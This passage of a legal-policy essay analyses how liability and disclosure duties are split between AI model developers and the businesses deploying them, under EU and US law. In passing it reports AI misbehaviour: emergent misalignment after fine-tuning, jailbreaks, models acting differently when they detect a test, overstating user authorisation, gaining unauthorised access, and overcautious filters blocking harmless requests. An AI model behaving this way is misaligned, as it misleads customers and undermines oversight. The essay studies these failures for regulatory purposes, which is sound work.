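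2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Anyone who makes such a change outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies the product, becomes a manufacturer of it. They can escape liability by proving that the defect is in a part the change did not affect.

The test has no computation threshold, so even a tiny fine-tune can meet it. The first condition, though, could reward carelessness. A developer that included emergent misalignment in its risk assessment has foreseen the change, so the agency's fine-tuning may not count as substantial. A developer that never considered the subject could argue that the change was unforeseen and that the agency is now the manufacturer of the altered model. Courts could avoid this by asking what a proper assessment would have foreseen.

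The words "outside the original manufacturer's control" may matter even more. Under the Directive, a manufacturer controls a modification that it authorises or consents to. A developer that sells fine-tuning, runs it on its own computers and keeps the resulting copy has surely authorised the modification. The developer has a better case for lack of control if the deployer downloads the weights and modifies them, although a licence that expressly permits modification might count as consent.

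The agency's own defence is hard to apply to models. A mechanic who replaces a car's brakes can show that the steering was untouched, but fine-tuning may adjust weights throughout a model, and the agency cannot trace the susceptibility to emergent misalignment to a part it left alone. The agency remains liable to the customer in any case, as the manufacturer of the assistant, so the test mainly decides whether she can also claim against the developer.

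American law has no equivalent test for models, so a claimant would have to rely on the component parts doctrine or on negligence. She could argue that a model that behaves maliciously after a little bad training was defective before that training. Models do vary in susceptibility, since GPT-4o mini showed no emergent misalignment unless the researchers asked it for code. But it is a much weaker model, which makes it a poor example of a safer alternative design.

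### Two proposals

Hacker and Holweg would keep the Commission's threshold but also have the business carry out a *consequence scan*, a structured look at what might go wrong, how badly, how often and how easily anyone would notice. If the scan revealed major risks, the business would become a model provider however little computation it had used. A system that looks up documents in an ordinary company archive would normally pass, but one that looks them up in a nuclear regulator's files would not.

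They would also align the two bodies of law, so that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act becomes a new manufacturer under the Directive. Small companies would have simpler paperwork but the same liability. The developer would test the original model under general conditions, and the business that adapted it would test the new version in its own setting. Both versions would remain available for comparison.

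| Rule | What gives the agency the developer's role | Fine-tuning on 6,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Article 25 | Rebranding or substantially modifying a high-risk system, or a change to a high-risk purpose | Probably not, as the assistant is not high-risk |
| Commission's guidelines | A third of the original training computation | No |
| Product Liability Directive | An unforeseen change that adds danger, outside the developer's control | Possibly, mainly with downloaded weights |
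| Hacker and Holweg | The Commission's threshold, or major risks in a scan | Only if the scan finds the danger |

The joint testing is the most useful part of this. The scan would probably catch a dataset of hate speech or wrong medical advice. But the research on distillation exposes a weakness, because someone who inspects thousands of correct answers to science questions has no reason to suspect them. A scan therefore has to include tests of the finished model, with cues drawn from the training data, and a small travel agency may be unable to run those tests well.

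Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, start from that difficulty. They define a "downstream developer" as anyone who modifies another company's model, which includes many deployers but not those that use a model unmodified. Downstream developers are numerous and varied, and they often know too little about the original model to find the risks they have created. The original developer cannot predict every modification. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung compare three options: regulating downstream developers directly, making the original developer limit the risks of modification, and relying on voluntary guidance and clearer tort law. They recommend issuing guidance now and, whenever lawmakers regulate original developers, requiring those developers to limit the risks of modification. They would regulate downstream developers directly only where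 those developers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

That order makes sense for fine-tuning that a developer sells, because one company can screen the data and inspect the results for thousands of customers. Williams and colleagues concede that it might make developers too restrictive. It also does little about weights that are already public, because only the person who modifies the model is left to regulate.

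### When the developer changes the model

A deployer's product may also start behaving differently when the deployer has changed nothing. The agency tests its assistant in March. In June the developer replaces the model but keeps its name, and the assistant begins answering medical questions that it used to refer to a doctor. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had started flattering people and agreeing with them too readily. Safety fixes can also cause problems. Anthropic's new filter for Fable 5, for example, blocked harmless programming requests more often.

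Rerunning the old tests may not reveal what has changed. In peralice's small experiment, Fable 5.2 behaved much better when the prompt mentioned a benchmark, while Fable 5.1's behaviour hardly changed. A deployer whose tests looked like a benchmark would therefore have overestimated how much the update improved the model's behaviour.

A developer's update can also change the effect of the deployer's own data. Dubiński and colleagues trained two OpenAI models on the insecure code that users had requested for teaching. When given a cue that resembled the training examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 0.3% of the time and GPT-4.1 did so 7.1% of the time. If the developer retired the older model, an agency that had fine-tuned it safely could repeat the process on the newer one with the same examples and get a worse result. The developer's change would then be the more obvious cause, but the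 agency would still have put an untested model in front of customers.

The law on updates favours the injured person more clearly than the law on fine-tuning. The Directive's defence for defects that arise after release does not cover updates within the developer's control, and an update that amounts to a substantial modification may count as a new product. That could bring a model released before 9 December 2026 under the new rules. In the United States, the test under Section 5 is whether the component the seller supplied was defective. A developer that hosts its model supplies it again with every answer, so a court should examine the version that answered the customer, not the one the agency tested in March.

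The agency's responsibility depends on whether it had notice of the change and a choice about it. If the developer offered a fixed version but the agency selected a name that always points to the newest model, the agency accepted some risk of surprises and should have kept testing. If the developer replaced the model without warning, the agency could hardly have acted in time. Staying on a fixed version also has a drawback, because the agency misses later safety fixes. A customer hurt by a flaw that the developer had already corrected would ask why the agency was still running the old model.

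## What must a developer tell a deployer?

An agency that isn't told about a change of model cannot test the new version before its customers use it. The developer knows many other things about the model that the agency has no way to find out. A fact is worth telling the agency if it could change one of four decisions: whether to use the model at all, what the assistant may do without an employee's approval, what to look for in the logs, and when to switch the assistant off. By that standard, European law requires developers to disclose a good deal that is of little use, but not most of what the agency needs.

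### What the agency could use

| Information | Hidden disposition | Jailbreak | Emergent misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions that trigger it | Topics and pressures under which the model was less honest | Weakly defended subjects and channels, such as web pages | Training data, goals and tools that led to misconduct |
| Measured rates | Cases per conversation, number of trials, signs that the model noticed the test | Time or money an attacker needed, by subject | Rates before and after adaptation, with and without cues |
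| Effects of fine-tuning | Whether further training hides or strengthens it | How far ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals | Smallest share of bad examples that had an effect |
| Signs in the logs | Advice that changes when a booking depends on it | One user rewording a refused request many times | Actions that nobody asked for |
| Remaining uncertainty | Tendencies nobody looked for | Attacks reported since release | Combinations of tools nobody tested |

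The agency can act most easily on the trigger conditions. If it learns that the model plays down medical risks when a booking is at stake, it can send health questions to an employee without knowing why the model behaves this way.

A rate is harder to use because it may not carry over to the deployer's product. If the developer reports dangerous reassurance in 1 of every 10,000 test conversations, an agency with 20,000 conversations a month should expect about two cases a month only if the rate carries over. The developer may have tested the model without system instructions or tools, or tested a version it has since replaced. The model may also have recognised the test. The developer therefore has to describe the test as well as the result, including how much the model's awareness of being tested changed its behaviour. Anthropic's November card lacked that last figure, according to cheema.

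The agency needs to know which channels are vulnerable to jailbreaks so that it can keep sensitive data away from them. The exact wording of an attack is of little use to it.

Findings about fine-tuning are useful to the agency only before it trains anything. For instance, OpenAI found that bad examples left a trace inside the model even when they made up only 5% of the training data, which can help the agency decide how carefully to check its old conversations.

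The agency can also use information about what the developer does not know. If it learns that nobody has tested the model with a payment tool, it can cap purchases or have an employee approve them.

### What Article 53 requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a general-purpose model to document it for businesses that intend to build it into their own systems. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models that were on the market before that date have until 2 August 2027. According to the Act's *Recital 101*, these businesses need to understand the model well to integrate it and to meet their own legal duties. *Annex XII* lists the minimum that the documentation must contain.

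| What Annex XII requires | What the agency can do with it |
|---|---|
| Intended tasks and suitable kinds of system | Decide whether to use the model |
| Acceptable use policy | Rule out forbidden uses |
| Release date and methods of distribution | Check which model it has |
| How the model interacts with outside hardware and software | Plan which tools to connect |
| Relevant software versions | Keep the product working |
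| Architecture and number of parameters | Very little |
| Type, format and maximum size of inputs and outputs | Build the product |
| Licence | Find out whether it may modify the model |
| Technical means of integration | Build the product |
| Type, origin and curation of training and test data | Spot obvious gaps, such as a missing language |

The agency learns from the list how many parameters the model has, but nothing about its test results, known failures, resistance to jailbreaks or the effects of fine-tuning. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, includes a separate duty to record test results in a technical file. But the developer has to show that file only to the Commission's AI Office and national authorities, and only if they ask.

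The list is only a minimum. The documentation must also give the agency a good understanding of the model's "capabilities and limitations", so a developer that knew its model wrongly reassured divers and sent only the listed items would arguably breach the requirement. Gardhouse and colleagues are less hopeful, because the Act does not specify what a good understanding involves. A developer could report strong general performance and add a few broad caveats, and the agency would have few procedures for demanding more. The agency can complain to the AI Office under Article 89, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

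The EU's Code of Practice, which developers can follow to show that they comply, gives the agency a better way to ask. The *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), archived by AGORA, requires signatories to answer a request within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances. The request must be for information the agency needs to understand the model and meet its duties under the Act, and the developer may still protect trade secrets. Gardhouse and colleagues record that 24 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the Code by summer 2026, but Meta had refused.

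Signatories can use the standard *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, for national authorities or for businesses that build on the model. Developers should give those businesses the items marked for them without waiting for a request. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's guide, lists the form's topics: general information, model properties, distribution and licences, use, the training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption. The list has no heading for known failures, so the agency would have to ask about them, and it is hard to ask a precise question about a problem you don't suspect. A standard set of questions, such as the five rows of the first table, would help a small business more than an open invitation to ask.

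Some deployers have no right to documentation under Article 53. If a software firm builds the assistant and sells it to the agency, the developer owes the documentation only to the firm. A developer is exempt from this duty if it publishes the model's weights under a free and open-source licence, along with information on the model's architecture and use, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that lead to this classification if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

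### High-risk systems

The rules for high-risk systems come much closer to what a deployer needs. Suppose the agency buys a tool that ranks applicants for jobs as tour guides. Hiring tools are on the Act's high-risk list, so under Article 13 the tool's provider has to supply instructions that cover:

- the accuracy and robustness it measured, and any known circumstances that could change them;
- known or foreseeable circumstances, including foreseeable misuse, that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights;
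- performance for particular groups of people, where appropriate;
- the measures for human oversight; and
- how to collect and interpret the logs, where relevant.

Article 14 also requires the provider to design the tool so that its overseers can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the agency to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months.

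Gardhouse and colleagues argue that although a provider has to specify oversight measures, the Act does not clearly oblige a deployer to carry them out. This criticism holds when the provider's instructions are vague, but it seems too pessimistic when they are specific. If the instructions require the agency to have an employee review every rejected applicant, an agency that skips the review is not following them. Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their resources "for the purpose of implementing" the provider's measures, which suggests that lawmakers expected deployers to implement them.

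The provider of the hiring tool cannot describe the limits of a model it did not train. Article 25(4) therefore requires a written agreement between the provider and its supplier that sets out the information and technical access the provider needs. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is unclear how a developer that lets anyone download its model's weights could sign an agreement with every business that builds a high-risk system on them.

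The EU strengthened a related duty in July 2026, when it first formally amended the Act (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). When a business turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must now tell it about "known limitations and failure modes" and give it technical access for testing. No other duty in the Act so plainly requires disclosure of failures. But the duty does not apply if the provider clearly specifies that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A developer could put that in its standard terms and still sell to recruiters. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the Commission's draft guidelines on a neighbouring question, which would disregard a bare disclaimer if the provider's other materials indicate that high-risk uses are feasible and foreseeable. Courts could treat this exception the same way.

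These high-risk duties do not apply yet. The same amendments postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the high-risk list, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly. Even after those dates, the agency can probably rely only on Article 53 for its travel assistant.

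### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish a report with each new model, stating its intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments in the report and publish a framework for managing that risk. They must report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

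A travel agency can read what developers publish under these laws, but those documents are not written for it. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm from a model that misleads one diver at a time falls far below that threshold. Developers send incident reports to the state, which has no duty to share them with businesses using the same model. So an agency in Ohio would learn of a failure only if the developer or the state chose to announce it.

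### What developers publish

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, when IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers changed both the indicators and the list of companies between the two editions, so the drop does not measure how much more secretive any one developer became.

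Developers disclosed least about their training data, training computation, and how people use the models after release and with what effects. The missing information about use hurts deployers most, because other businesses' experience with a model is the closest thing they have to a test in real conditions. A high score on the index also does not prove that a model is safe or that its documentation is useful, because the index gives credit for disclosure, and a developer can earn points for facts that would not change any of the agency's decisions.

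Some system cards do contain what a deployer needs, though it takes work to extract. Anthropic's September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, gives an agency reason to take at least four precautions:

- Have the agency's own software check that the customer confirmed a purchase, since the model sometimes overstated what a user had authorised.
- Remove claims that may be untrue from the system instructions, such as a promise that the agency's prices are always the lowest, since the model may repeat them knowingly.
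- Leave sales targets out of the instructions, given the model's weaker honesty under pressure.
- Give more weight to the record of what the assistant did than to its written reasoning, which the model can control.

The card's most reassuring number is a misconduct rate below 0.01%, but the agency cannot use it to estimate how many incidents to expect. The rate comes from Anthropic's internal monitoring, not from customers' conversations with a travel assistant.

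A developer could translate its findings into precautions once for all its customers. Two pages matching each important finding with a precaution would probably prevent more harm than another 50 pages of results. The two pages would take little work to write, since the developer already has the findings.

### After the launch

Much of what the agency needs to know will emerge only after it has launched its product. Signatories of the Code must keep their documentation up to date and retain old versions for ten years. The agency must receive the current version, but AGORA's text sets no deadline for alerting existing customers to a newly discovered failure. Under Article 55, the developer of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, but it has no matching duty to tell deployers, who might be able to prevent another incident.

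American tort law may fill part of this gap. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability, which not every state follows, makes a seller liable for failing to warn after the sale if a reasonable seller would have done so. A court asks whether:

1. the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm;
2. it can identify the people to warn, who are probably unaware of the danger;
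3. it can reach them effectively, and they can act on the warning; and
4. the risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning them.

A developer that sells access to its model easily meets the second and third conditions, because it has an account and an email address for every customer and can warn them with little effort. A developer that publishes weights may not know who is running them, but it can still post a notice where people download the model.

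The agency also needs warning before the switch to a new version, and enough time to run the same tests on both versions. The notice should state which behaviours changed, including those that got worse. If a new safety filter blocks harmless questions about allergies, the agency will want to know before customers are affected. In an emergency, the developer may have to change the model first and explain afterwards.

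Deployers also have to send information back to the developer. Suppose a dangerous answer appears once in 10,000 conversations, and 40 small agencies each have 2,000 conversations a month. Each agency would see one case every five months on average and might dismiss it as a fluke. Together they would see about eight a month, enough to reveal a pattern if somebody collects the reports.

The AI Act requires incident reports only for high-risk systems. A deployer that identifies a serious incident, such as a death or serious harm to someone's health, must immediately inform the provider first, and then the authorities. If it has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, it must also suspend use. The provider must investigate the risk with the deployer. But Gardhouse and colleagues find no specific requirement for the provider to report its findings, so the deployer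 may never learn the cause.

A travel agency that runs an ordinary travel assistant doesn't have to report problems, and it has reasons not to. Its report could become evidence against it, and the transcript may contain a customer's medical details. A developer could make reporting easier by accepting transcripts without names and sharing its findings with every agency that reported a problem.

### Secrets, attackers and long documents

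Developers object that disclosure would expose trade secrets. Article 53 of the Act addresses this by making the documentation duty subject to the protection of confidential business information. But a deployer mostly needs to know how the model behaves, which reveals little about how the developer built it. A competitor gains almost nothing from learning that a model plays down medical risks when a booking is at stake. Annex XII is wrong to prioritize the model's architecture and size over its failures, because the architecture and size are more likely to be commercially sensitive and less useful to the agency.

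The risk of helping attackers is more serious, because a published list of a model's weakest subjects would show them where to start. *Tiered access* partly addresses this risk. The public would learn the general kind of weakness, deployers would get a confidential annex on the affected subjects and channels, and only auditors would see the attacks themselves. If the developer can repair a flaw quickly, it could withhold the details until the repair is in place.

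The confidential annex works only if the developer checks the identity of each business that receives it, because an attacker can open an account and call himself a deployer. Even then, a document sent to thousands of companies will probably leak, so the developer should write it on that assumption and concentrate on the precaution. For example, the instruction "Let the database enforce access to bookings, and do not rely on the model to refuse" would have protected the woman in the hotel without helping a stalker.

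The objection about length is the easiest for developers to meet. A small agency will not read 200 pages, and a developer worried about lawsuits has reason to list every conceivable danger, which buries the important ones. A short summary helps, but the developer may choose the wrong things to include. Supplying tests along with the summary would be safer. The agency could run a few hundred questions about health, refunds and personal data on its finished assistant and compare the answers with the developer's results for the original model. It would then learn how its own product behaves, which it cannot learn from any document about the original model. The amended Article 25(2) already includes access for testing, but only for the narrow group of businesses it protects.

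Independent auditors can examine material that no developer would send to a travel agency. In the hidden-objective experiment, only the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, which suggests that this access matters. An audit also gives the agency better evidence than the developer's own account. But the auditor usually examines the original model, while the agency deploys a modified one. If the developer also chooses and pays the auditor, it may prefer one that asks fewer questions. The agency would need to see the audit's scope and the problems the auditor found, because it could not learn what to watch for from a certificate alone.

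Large customers can sometimes get such information by asking. Hopkins and colleagues observe that big enterprise users can have notable influence over model providers, while many other participants in these supply chains receive little documentation. A bank could refuse to sign a contract without a private briefing, but a travel agency with six employees would not have the leverage to do so. Minimum legal duties therefore most help the deployers who are least able to find a model's faults themselves.

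### When information is not enough

A developer cannot disclose a tendency that it has not found, and even extensive knowledge may not prevent failure in a new setting. Claude lost money when Anthropic let it run a small vending business in the company's offices. Results there improved after Anthropic upgraded the models and added better oversight, including a second AI agent as "CEO". Gardhouse and colleagues report that when the same system then went to the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The people there had found new ways to manipulate it.

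People who know about a failing may still not act on it. Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems through two failings that its system cards had already described. A travel agency with a summary of those cards would be unlikely to handle such failings any better.

Rare failures are also hard for human reviewers to catch, because false alarms far outnumber real ones. The agency has 20,000 conversations a month, two of them dangerous. Suppose the developer supplies a monitor that catches 90% of dangerous answers and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. Each month it will flag about 200 harmless conversations and, on average, 1.8 dangerous ones. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real, and an employee who has dismissed 150 false alarms may well dismiss a real one too. The developer should therefore disclose both the monitor's false alarm rate and its detection rate,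 since the agency needs both to work out whether review is practical.

An assistant can send a message or make a payment before anyone reads the log. Gardhouse and colleagues note that an emergency stop works only if somebody has specified in advance what should trigger it, and that returning a system to a safe state may be impossible after an irreversible action. Asking the assistant to explain itself is also unreliable. Reed and colleagues warn that the explanation may be plausible without necessarily reflecting how the model reached its decision.

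Oversight also costs money. If an employee has to approve every answer, the agency saves little by having an assistant, so it will be tempted to let her approve answers in batches without reading them. Stopping use of a model can also be expensive if the application was built around that model's peculiarities and has to be moved to another.

Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that a party can fairly be held accountable only if it has both knowledge and control. Disclosure supplies only the knowledge. If the developer tells the agency that the model sometimes gives false medical reassurance, the agency can keep medical questions away from the assistant, and it has little excuse if it does not. A general warning that the model may have undiscovered tendencies adds to the agency's knowledge but gives it nothing specific to watch for, so it should do little to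 protect the developer.

A developer's warning about a rare failure can affect what a travel agency lets its assistant do, even if the agency can't detect every failure in time. Mistakes in reading a booking or suggesting a hotel are easy to correct afterwards, but sending money or passport details to a stranger is not. The agency can reserve irreversible actions for its employees, so that it no longer depends on someone spotting the one bad conversation in 10,000.

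## How is the loss divided, and can contracts move it?

When precautions fail, the injured person usually turns first to the business she dealt with, because she often doesn't know whose model it used. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36 and applied within a week. Air Canada refused because another page of its site ruled out applications after travel. It argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was just part of the airline's website,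 and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

Moffatt won on *negligent misrepresentation*, which means carelessly giving someone false information that they reasonably rely on. This claim can cover a purely financial loss, which ordinary negligence rarely does. The defendant must owe the claimant a duty of care, and the tribunal found that the airline owed Moffatt one because of their commercial relationship. A developer seldom has such a relationship with a deployer's customers, so when a false statement costs a customer only money, the deployer may be the only company the customer can successfully sue.

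The decision does not help determine how a deployer and a developer should divide a loss. No supplier took part in the case, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it was using.

### When the vendor acts for the employer

Rejected job applicants have more reason to pursue the supplier, because the employer may not know why its software turned them down. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday rather than the employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's hiring software and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later.

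American discrimination statutes cover "any agent" of an employer. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that a software vendor can be such an agent if employers delegate to it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants. She asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that secretly builds a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. The employers could not be liable for intentional discrimination they didn't know about, so nobody would be liable unless the vendor was liable as their agent.

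Lin was deciding only whether the case could continue. She dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination but allowed his claims of *disparate impact*, which concern practices that disproportionately exclude a protected group, regardless of intent. Disparate impact claims are well suited to cases where a model has a hidden disposition, because the applicant does not have to show that the vendor knew about it.

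In May 2025, Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to join the age claim, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June 2026, she let claims under California law proceed, along with a claim that the software uses signs of disability, such as gaps in employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to reject wider classes that it says would include millions of applicants, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone.

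Workday describes itself as a software vendor that made none of the decisions in dispute. It argues that each customer turns on and configures the features, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. A foundation model developer could make the same argument more strongly. Workday sells a hiring tool and knows what it is for, but a developer whose model runs inside such a tool has not taken over any employer's hiring. The agency theory will therefore probably reach the company that sells the finished tool but not the developer of the model inside it.

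Suing the vendor does not release the employer from liability. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since 1 October 2026 Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims.

### The whole loss or only a share

Suppose the diver sues both the travel agency and the developer, and both are liable. Under *joint and several liability*, she may collect the whole loss from either one. The company that pays then has *recourse*, a claim against the other company for its share. Under *several* liability, each company owes her only its own share. The difference matters most when one company cannot pay, because the other must cover the unpaid share under joint and several liability, while the diver bears it under several liability.

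*Webb*, the California asbestos case, shows how a jury may divide fault between a supplier and its buyer. A warehouseman developed cancer after handling asbestos pipe. The jury assigned 49% of the fault to Johns-Manville, which made the pipe; 18% to Special Electric, which had supplied Johns-Manville with asbestos; and 33% to others. The trial court set the verdict aside, but the Supreme Court of California held that the evidence supported it.

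American states differ on how such percentages affect what the injured person can collect. Suppose the losses were $1,000,000 in medical bills and lost earnings and $500,000 for pain and suffering, and only the supplier could pay.

| Rule | What a supplier with 18% of the fault owes |
|---|---|
| Joint liability for everything | $1,500,000 |
| California's usual rule: joint for financial losses, several for pain and suffering | $1,090,000 |
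| Several liability for everything | $270,000 |

Texas normally imposes joint liability only on a defendant with more than 50% of the fault. Under the *Webb* split, even Johns-Manville would have owed only its own share there. California has an exception that favours the injured person. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997), an appeals court refused to let a bicycle company reduce its strict liability by blaming others that had supplied the same defective product. If a court treated the assistant and its model as one defective product, the agency and the developer might each be liable for the diver's full damages.

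The European Product Liability Directive makes all liable companies jointly and severally liable. The text adopted by the Council of the European Union lets a court reduce the award if the injured person was also at fault, which could matter if the diver ignored an obvious warning. She has three years to sue from when she knew or should have known of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. If she could not reasonably have found out whose model the agency used, the three years for suing the developer have not started.

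A company that compensates the injured person may seek recovery from the other liable companies, but the Directive leaves the division between them to national law. Under its one special rule on software, a manufacturer that builds in someone else's software has no recourse against the software's maker if the manufacturer waived that right by contract and the maker was a small enterprise when it released the software. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets, so the leading developers are too big to qualify. National law will have to determine whether a deployer can validly waive its recourse against a large developer.

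Recourse also has limited value, because the agency has to bring a second claim and prove the developer's share. It may have to do this without the developer's test results, which Article 9 does not entitle it to see.

### Which division gets both companies to act?

How a court divides losses also affects what companies do before anyone is hurt. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that the assistant causes harm of 1,000,000. The developer can fix the model for 20,000 a year, and the agency can check medical answers for 15,000. Each precaution halves the chance of harm.

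The expected harm is 100,000 a year with neither precaution, 50,000 with one and 25,000 with both. The totals below include the cost of the precautions. Taking both precautions is cheapest overall, but whether both companies act depends on how they share the harm.

| Precautions | Total yearly cost | Equal split: developer | Equal split: agency | Fault rule: developer | Fault rule: agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
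| Neither | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Fix alone | 70,000 | 45,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 50,000 |
| Check alone | 65,000 | 25,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 15,000 |
| Both | 60,000 | 32,500 | 27,500 | 32,500 | 27,500 |

If each company always pays half the harm, only one of them will act. Once the agency runs its check, the developer's fix would prevent another 25,000 of expected harm, but it would cost the developer 20,000 and save it only half of that harm, 12,500. If the developer has already made the fix, the agency's check would cost the agency 15,000 and also save it only 12,500. Each company would act if it knew the other would not, so each has a reason to wait.

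A fault rule removes that reason. Suppose a company pays for all the harm if it alone skips a worthwhile precaution, and the two companies split the harm equally otherwise. American judges often rely on *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), which treats a company as careless if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it would have prevented. Both precautions pass that test, because even the second one prevents 25,000 in expected harm. When the developer makes the fix and the agency runs its check, the developer's cost is 32,500 and the agency's is 27,500. If only one of them skips its precaution, that company's cost rises to 50,000. Each company therefore saves money by taking its precaution, whether or not the other does.

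The fault rule works only if the agency knows about the danger. Suppose the developer makes the fix but hides that the model still sometimes gives false medical reassurance. The agency thinks the remaining chance of harm is 1% a year, when it is really 5%, so it believes the check, which costs 15,000, would prevent only 5,000 of expected harm. It sensibly skips the check, and a court could hardly call that careless. As a result, the total cost rises from 60,000 to 70,000.

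Whether the developer gains by hiding the failure depends on who bears a loss that is nobody's fault. If the two companies split such losses, the developer's cost is 45,000 when it hides the failure and 32,500 when it discloses it, so it should disclose. Under ordinary negligence, though, a loss without fault stays with the injured person. The developer then pays only the 20,000 for the fix, whether it discloses or not, so it could decide to keep quiet to avoid losing even one sale. A court can correct this by treating concealment as careless. A developer that hid the failure would then pay 70,000, which covers all the harm as well as the fix.

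Real courts rarely know these costs or probabilities. The example also sets the whole cost of the fix against one agency, but if 100 agencies used the model, the fix would cost 200 per agency.

### What developers' terms do to the division

A contract between the two companies can override a fault rule. Developers sell access on standard terms that typically limit what a customer can recover and make the customer responsible for third-party claims.

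ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, an AI-written summary, reports that disputes go to arbitration and that a customer can recover at most what it paid OpenAI in the previous twelve months. ConductAtlas also quotes a clause in which OpenAI accepts no liability for test versions of its services. The site's *Limitation of Liability Cap*, which covers Anthropic, describes the same twelve-month limit and adds that neither side owes the other for indirect losses such as lost profits. Both summaries are automated, so a business should check the clauses themselves before relying on them.

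A twelve-month cap lets a small deployer recover very little. If the travel agency pays the developer $2,000 a month, it can recover at most $24,000, or 2.4% of a $1,000,000 payment to an injured diver. The cap also weakens the developer's reason to make the fix in the worked example. If the injured person sued only the agency, a developer that skipped the $20,000 fix would face at most $2,400 a year in expected recourse, 10% of the cap.

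An *indemnity* is a promise to cover someone else's loss. ConductAtlas reports that OpenAI's customers must cover third-party claims arising from their use of the service, including OpenAI's legal costs. The developers give indemnities too, but mainly for intellectual property. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, cover claims that a customer's use of the model's output infringes someone's rights, with exceptions that depend partly on what the customer knew. Anthropic makes a similar promise to customers that followed its terms, according to ConductAtlas' *IP Indemnification by Anthropic*. These promises would help the agency if the assistant copied a guidebook, but they wouldn't cover a claim from a diver who was misled by the assistant.

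Usage rules can shift more of the loss to the deployer. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 barred tailored medical advice unless a licensed professional was appropriately involved. Under such a rule, an agency that let its assistant answer the diver's question would probably have broken its contract, and might have to reimburse the developer for the cost of her claim. But the rule would also help the diver, since a developer that forbids medical advice has plainly foreseen that deployers' products might give it.

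In its overview *Liability for AI in the supply chain*, the English law firm Farrer & Co expects standard exclusions to protect the seller of a generic system, because a customer would struggle to show that they were unreasonable. The exclusions might not protect a seller that had lied about its product or seriously over-promised. The firm thinks a provider is more likely to be liable the more it adapts a system to one customer's needs, which is close to the American test of substantial participation.

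American courts also read some indemnities narrowly. Texas courts, for example, enforce a promise to cover another company's negligence only if the contract expressly says so. A clause covering claims "arising from use" might therefore not make the agency pay for the developer's careless testing.

### Why the injured person is not bound

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* are between Anthropic and the business that buys access. The diver never agreed to them, so a cap in them cannot limit what she may recover from Anthropic. Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive rules out any contractual limit on a company's liability to the injured person. In the United States, Section 18 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability has a similar rule that a disclaimer does not bar an otherwise valid claim for injury to a person from a new product, even if the injured person bought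 it herself.

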